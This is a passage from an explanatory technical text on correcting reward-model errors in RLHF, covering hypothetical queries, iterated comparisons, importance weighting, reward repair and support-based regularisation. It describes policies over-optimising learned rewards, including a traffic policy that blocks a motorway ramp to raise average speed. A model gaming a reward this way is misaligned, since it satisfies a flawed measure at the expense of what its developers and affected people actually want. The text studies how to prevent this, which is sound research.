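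The same researchers found a way to generate examples of poor behaviour without human labelling. They trained a policy to imitate a few demonstrations, made it act randomly some of the time, and assumed that more randomness meant worse behaviour. In a maze that the robot saw only as images, adding ten demonstrations this way raised the number of successes from 4 to 11 in 16 attempts. But random actions do not produce every kind of failure. Tien and colleagues also created bad attempts by making a good policy act randomly, and their reward models still learned the wrong rule.

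Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, go further and invent the behaviour to ask about. Their method, ReQueST, searches a dynamics model for four kinds of hypothetical behaviour:

- behaviour that several reward models disagree about
- behaviour with a high learned reward, which may be overrated
- behaviour with a low learned reward, which supplies examples of unsafe states
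- behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled

An adjustable penalty keeps the behaviour realistic. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, although Reddy and colleagues say comparisons could work too.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a map and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started in the lower left during training and in the upper right afterwards. The first demonstrations showed neutral positions in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, at the goal. From these, the reward model extrapolated that continuing past the goal was good, like the straight line in the answer-length example. The search for high learned reward therefore led to the upper right corner, where the user's labels corrected the error. The final agent never entered the trap, while agents trained on ordinary queries failed 75% of the time.

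Reddy and colleagues designed this test to favour hypothetical queries and allowed queries about any position on the map. It shows clearly how the method works but gives little evidence of how much it would help elsewhere. ReQueST also outperformed ordinary queries in a car-racing game with matching training and test conditions. Removing the low-reward queries hurt performance most there, because ordinary driving rarely showed unsafe states. Realistic queries worked best in that game, whereas the navigation task needed unrealistic ones. All the users were simulated. The method also needs a good dynamics model, which can be hard to learn. Language models don't need one, since any text can be shown directly to a judge, and the searches described in the previous section could supply the candidates.

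### Following the policy with new comparisons

Iterated training collects new comparisons from each new policy, so the queried region moves with the policy. If the policy has started writing answers three times the ideal length, some of the new pairs will contain them, and judges will reject them. A reward model whose slope can change at the ideal length will then learn that reward falls beyond it.

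The next policy stops writing overlong answers, so the next batch of comparisons may contain none. A reward model trained only on that batch would again have no data on long answers, and the old error could return. Keeping the earlier comparisons in the training data prevents this.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested several versions of this procedure over four rounds, with a gold reward model in place of human judges. The researchers varied which comparisons trained each reward model:

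- **All of them.** This worked best. The advantage was clearest at a KL divergence of 50 to 200 from the starting policy.
- **An equal sample from every round, the same size as one round.** This did slightly better than using only the newest comparisons.
- **Only the newest.** This still did much better than a single round of training, in which gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200.

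By the fourth round, the full pool was four times as large as the other two training sets, so much of its advantage may come from having more data. The equal sample is a fairer test of old comparisons against new ones, and its results suggest that old comparisons help a little even when they replace new ones.

The starting point of each policy mattered too. Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable choice, though it discards whatever the previous policy learned. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Starting partway between the two gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

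Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring outputs, so the researchers also compared the distributions of learned and gold scores. They rescaled both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = S(learned, learned) + S(gold, gold) − 2 × S(learned, gold)

S is the average similarity between scores from the two named sets. The similarity is near 1 for two scores that are close together and near 0 for two that are far apart. MMD is zero when the two distributions match. In the experiments, MMD fell at first, then rose again as the policy moved far from its starting point, especially in the first round.

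MMD can detect a mismatch that the averages miss, but it doesn't depend on which output received which score. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, for example, MMD would be zero on the starting policy's outputs even for the reward model that reverses the whole ranking.

Iteration reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Each round needs new labels, a new reward model and another run of reinforcement learning.

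### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapt the reward model to a changed policy without new labels. They argue that ordinary training aims at the wrong target when the reward model is misspecified. Let θ° be the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the starting policy's outputs, and θ* the parameters that give the lowest loss on the outputs of a later policy, πᵢ. By definition,

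Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

where Lᵢ is the average loss on the later policy's outputs. The two sides are typically equal only before the policy's first update. More comparisons from the starting policy bring the reward model closer to θ°, so even unlimited data would not lead it to θ*. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. The problem would disappear if the reward model were correctly specified and the comparisons determined its parameters.

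The proposed correction multiplies the loss for each comparison by an importance weight:

w = πᵢ(a) × πᵢ(b) / (π₁(a) × π₁(b))

Here a and b are the two responses, and π₁ is the starting policy. If the current policy makes one response three times as likely as π₁ does and the other response half as likely, the comparison gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh comparisons from the current policy.

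Weighting cannot reduce errors on responses that appear in no comparison, because they contribute no loss for a weight to multiply. This is true even though a language model gives every response some probability, which makes the formula valid in theory. If all the queried answers are shorter than the ideal length, the straight line stays the same whatever their weights.

Even where data exist, the weights can make the effective sample size very small. Suppose the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the current policy is the exact optimum for a correct reward model with β = 0.1. By a standard estimate of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², 10,000 weighted comparisons are then equivalent to about 400 unweighted ones. With β = 0.02, they are equivalent to about 16.

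For this reason, Ackermann and colleagues used much flatter weights in their language-model experiments. Their formula limits each weight to 10 and then raises it to the power 0.001, so no comparison can count for more than 0.23% above normal. Comparisons of responses that the policy has largely abandoned can still lose weight. The researchers retrained the reward model twice during policy training and measured how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's responses to reference responses:

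| Task and language model | Standard reinforcement learning | With corrected reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

These gains are large and required no extra labels, but the weights may not account for much of them. The method also measures KL divergence from the most recent policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a separate run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Neither ablation retrained the reward model with equal weights, so some of the remaining gain could come from switching to a reward model with different chance errors.

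A toy problem gives better evidence that the weights themselves help. Ackermann and colleagues used a reward network with only four hidden units, too small to represent the true reward, and did not flatten the weights. Ordinary training stalled, while the weighted version came close to the best policy in three rounds. The starting policy's samples covered much of the space in this problem, so there were relevant samples for the weights to emphasize.

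Reweighting also makes the reward model less accurate on outputs that the current policy no longer produces, much as concentrating queries near the performance frontier does. A reward model corrected this way could therefore be a poor choice for training a new policy from scratch.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that needs no new labels. It gives the reward model access to the policy's internal representations and updates the reward model throughout training. For each prompt, the response with the highest learned score is paired with the one with the lowest, and the reward model is trained to prefer the first. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over the same reinforcement learning without it. The method may help a reward model keep up with gradual changes in the policy, but it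 has no way to correct the most important error, which is giving the highest score to a worthless response. The update treats that response as the better one and tends to raise its score further.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Some tasks come with a hand-written reward that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep that reward and learn a correction, g, to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current sum, have a simulated judge compare its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, and refit g to all the comparisons so far.

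The usual Bradley–Terry loss can fix a wrongly ordered pair by raising the score of the preferred behaviour or lowering the score of the rejected one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties that favour lowering the rejected score. One keeps g near zero on pairs that the hand-written reward already orders correctly, and the other keeps it near zero on the preferred behaviour in the remaining pairs. Both penalties weaken over the rounds, in case the hand-written reward was too low somewhere.

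The traffic task shows why this is sensible. The hand-written reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the policy learned to block a motorway's entrance ramp so that no slower cars could join. The reward needed to be lower for that behaviour but was reasonable for much other behaviour. Across four tasks, the method eventually performed at least as well as every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and it usually needed fewer comparisons.

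A reference policy with random settings worked about as well as a sensible one, so comparisons can be useful without two good examples. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the results. It is only that the policy, once it stops changing, will be at least as good as the reference policy, which may be poor if its settings are random. The guarantee also assumes error-free labels.

In the glucose task, the hand-written reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. Even with the repair, new policies got worse with much longer training, probably because they behaved in ways that no earlier policy had, so no judge had compared that behaviour. The repair also needs a reasonable reward to start from. When the researchers replaced the hand-written reward with a random network, the repair failed to reach near-optimal performance even in their simplest task.

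### Keeping the policy near the data

A developer can also leave the reward model's errors uncorrected and keep the policy from producing the responses where they occur. The usual KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but closeness to that point may not indicate where the reward model is accurate. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the policy near the reward model's training data.

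Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in its training responses. If the policy chooses a token to which this output assigns zero probability, the method gives that choice the lowest possible value and leaves all other values unchanged. Language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the method needs a cut-off.

To test whether unfamiliar responses cause the reward model's errors, Dai and colleagues paired responses written during training with the original policy's responses to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the new response contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when it contained an unsupported one. The gap fits this explanation, but unsupported responses also became more common as training went on. Longer training gives a policy more opportunity to learn responses that the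 reward model overrates, which would lower accuracy even if unsupported tokens made no difference.

Gold reward kept rising under this method with reward models of three sizes, while most of the alternatives, including a KL penalty and ensembles of reward models, over-optimised. The method also let the policy move further from its starting point than a KL penalty could without over-optimising.

The restriction penalizes unfamiliar responses whether they are good or bad. A better answer that depends on a word missing from the training data would get the same penalty as gibberish. A response can also be unfamiliar as a whole even when its words are ordinary, so an overlong answer made of familiar sentences might pass the check. Dai and colleagues add that a new prompt may have no supported response.

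If judges compared only excellent outputs, a developer might want to keep the policy near those outputs. But a policy that started far from them, like the retrained runners in HalfCheetah, would get almost no guidance, because nearly everything it tried at first would receive the same minimum value.

### Dividing a fixed labelling budget

Every query spent away from the frontier is one fewer for telling good outputs apart. The loss can be small. In the answer-length example, suppose the reward model can learn one slope below the ideal length and another above it, and the developer can afford 1,000 comparisons. Moving 100 of them to pairs with x = 1 and x = 3 has this effect:

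| | All 1,000 below the ideal length | 900 below, 100 with an overlong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the slope below | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Standard error of the slope above | unlimited | 0.15 |

Losing those comparisons barely reduces precision, which depends on the square root of their number. The distant comparisons are valuable because there were none before and because the wide gap makes each one informative.

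The same 100 queries would make the reward model much less accurate if it could fit only a straight line. The best slope would change from 1 to about −0.78, and the model would misrank every pair of answers below the ideal length. Distant queries are therefore worthwhile only if the model is flexible enough to learn from them without losing accuracy near the frontier. Large neural networks are much more flexible than a straight line, so they should usually be closer to the first case.

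Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues normally used every query to compare the current policy with the reference policy. When they kept the number of queries the same but used half of them to compare the current policy's attempts with each other, early performance fell in two tasks and later performance fell in a third. In the pandemic task, however, the mixed queries eventually gave the better result. This is some evidence that comparisons with a distant policy help most at the start, when the reward model still has large errors, and that comparisons between the current policy's own attempts become more useful later.

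Distant queries can also be wasted. When Reddy and colleagues tested agents under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than ordinary queries in digit recognition and navigation, and sometimes did worse. Queries about outputs that no policy will produce make the reward model more accurate but don't improve any policy.

Among distant queries, the most useful comparisons involve the highest-scoring outputs from a large sample, because a policy is likely to move towards those outputs. Random outputs are much less useful because the reward model already judges most of them correctly. Labelling a few high-scoring outputs in every round costs little, and keeping old comparisons requires no new labels. A developer who will discard the reward model after one training run can spend most of the remaining budget near the frontier. If the reward model will also be used to train new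 policies from scratch, it needs more comparisons of the poor outputs that those policies will produce first.
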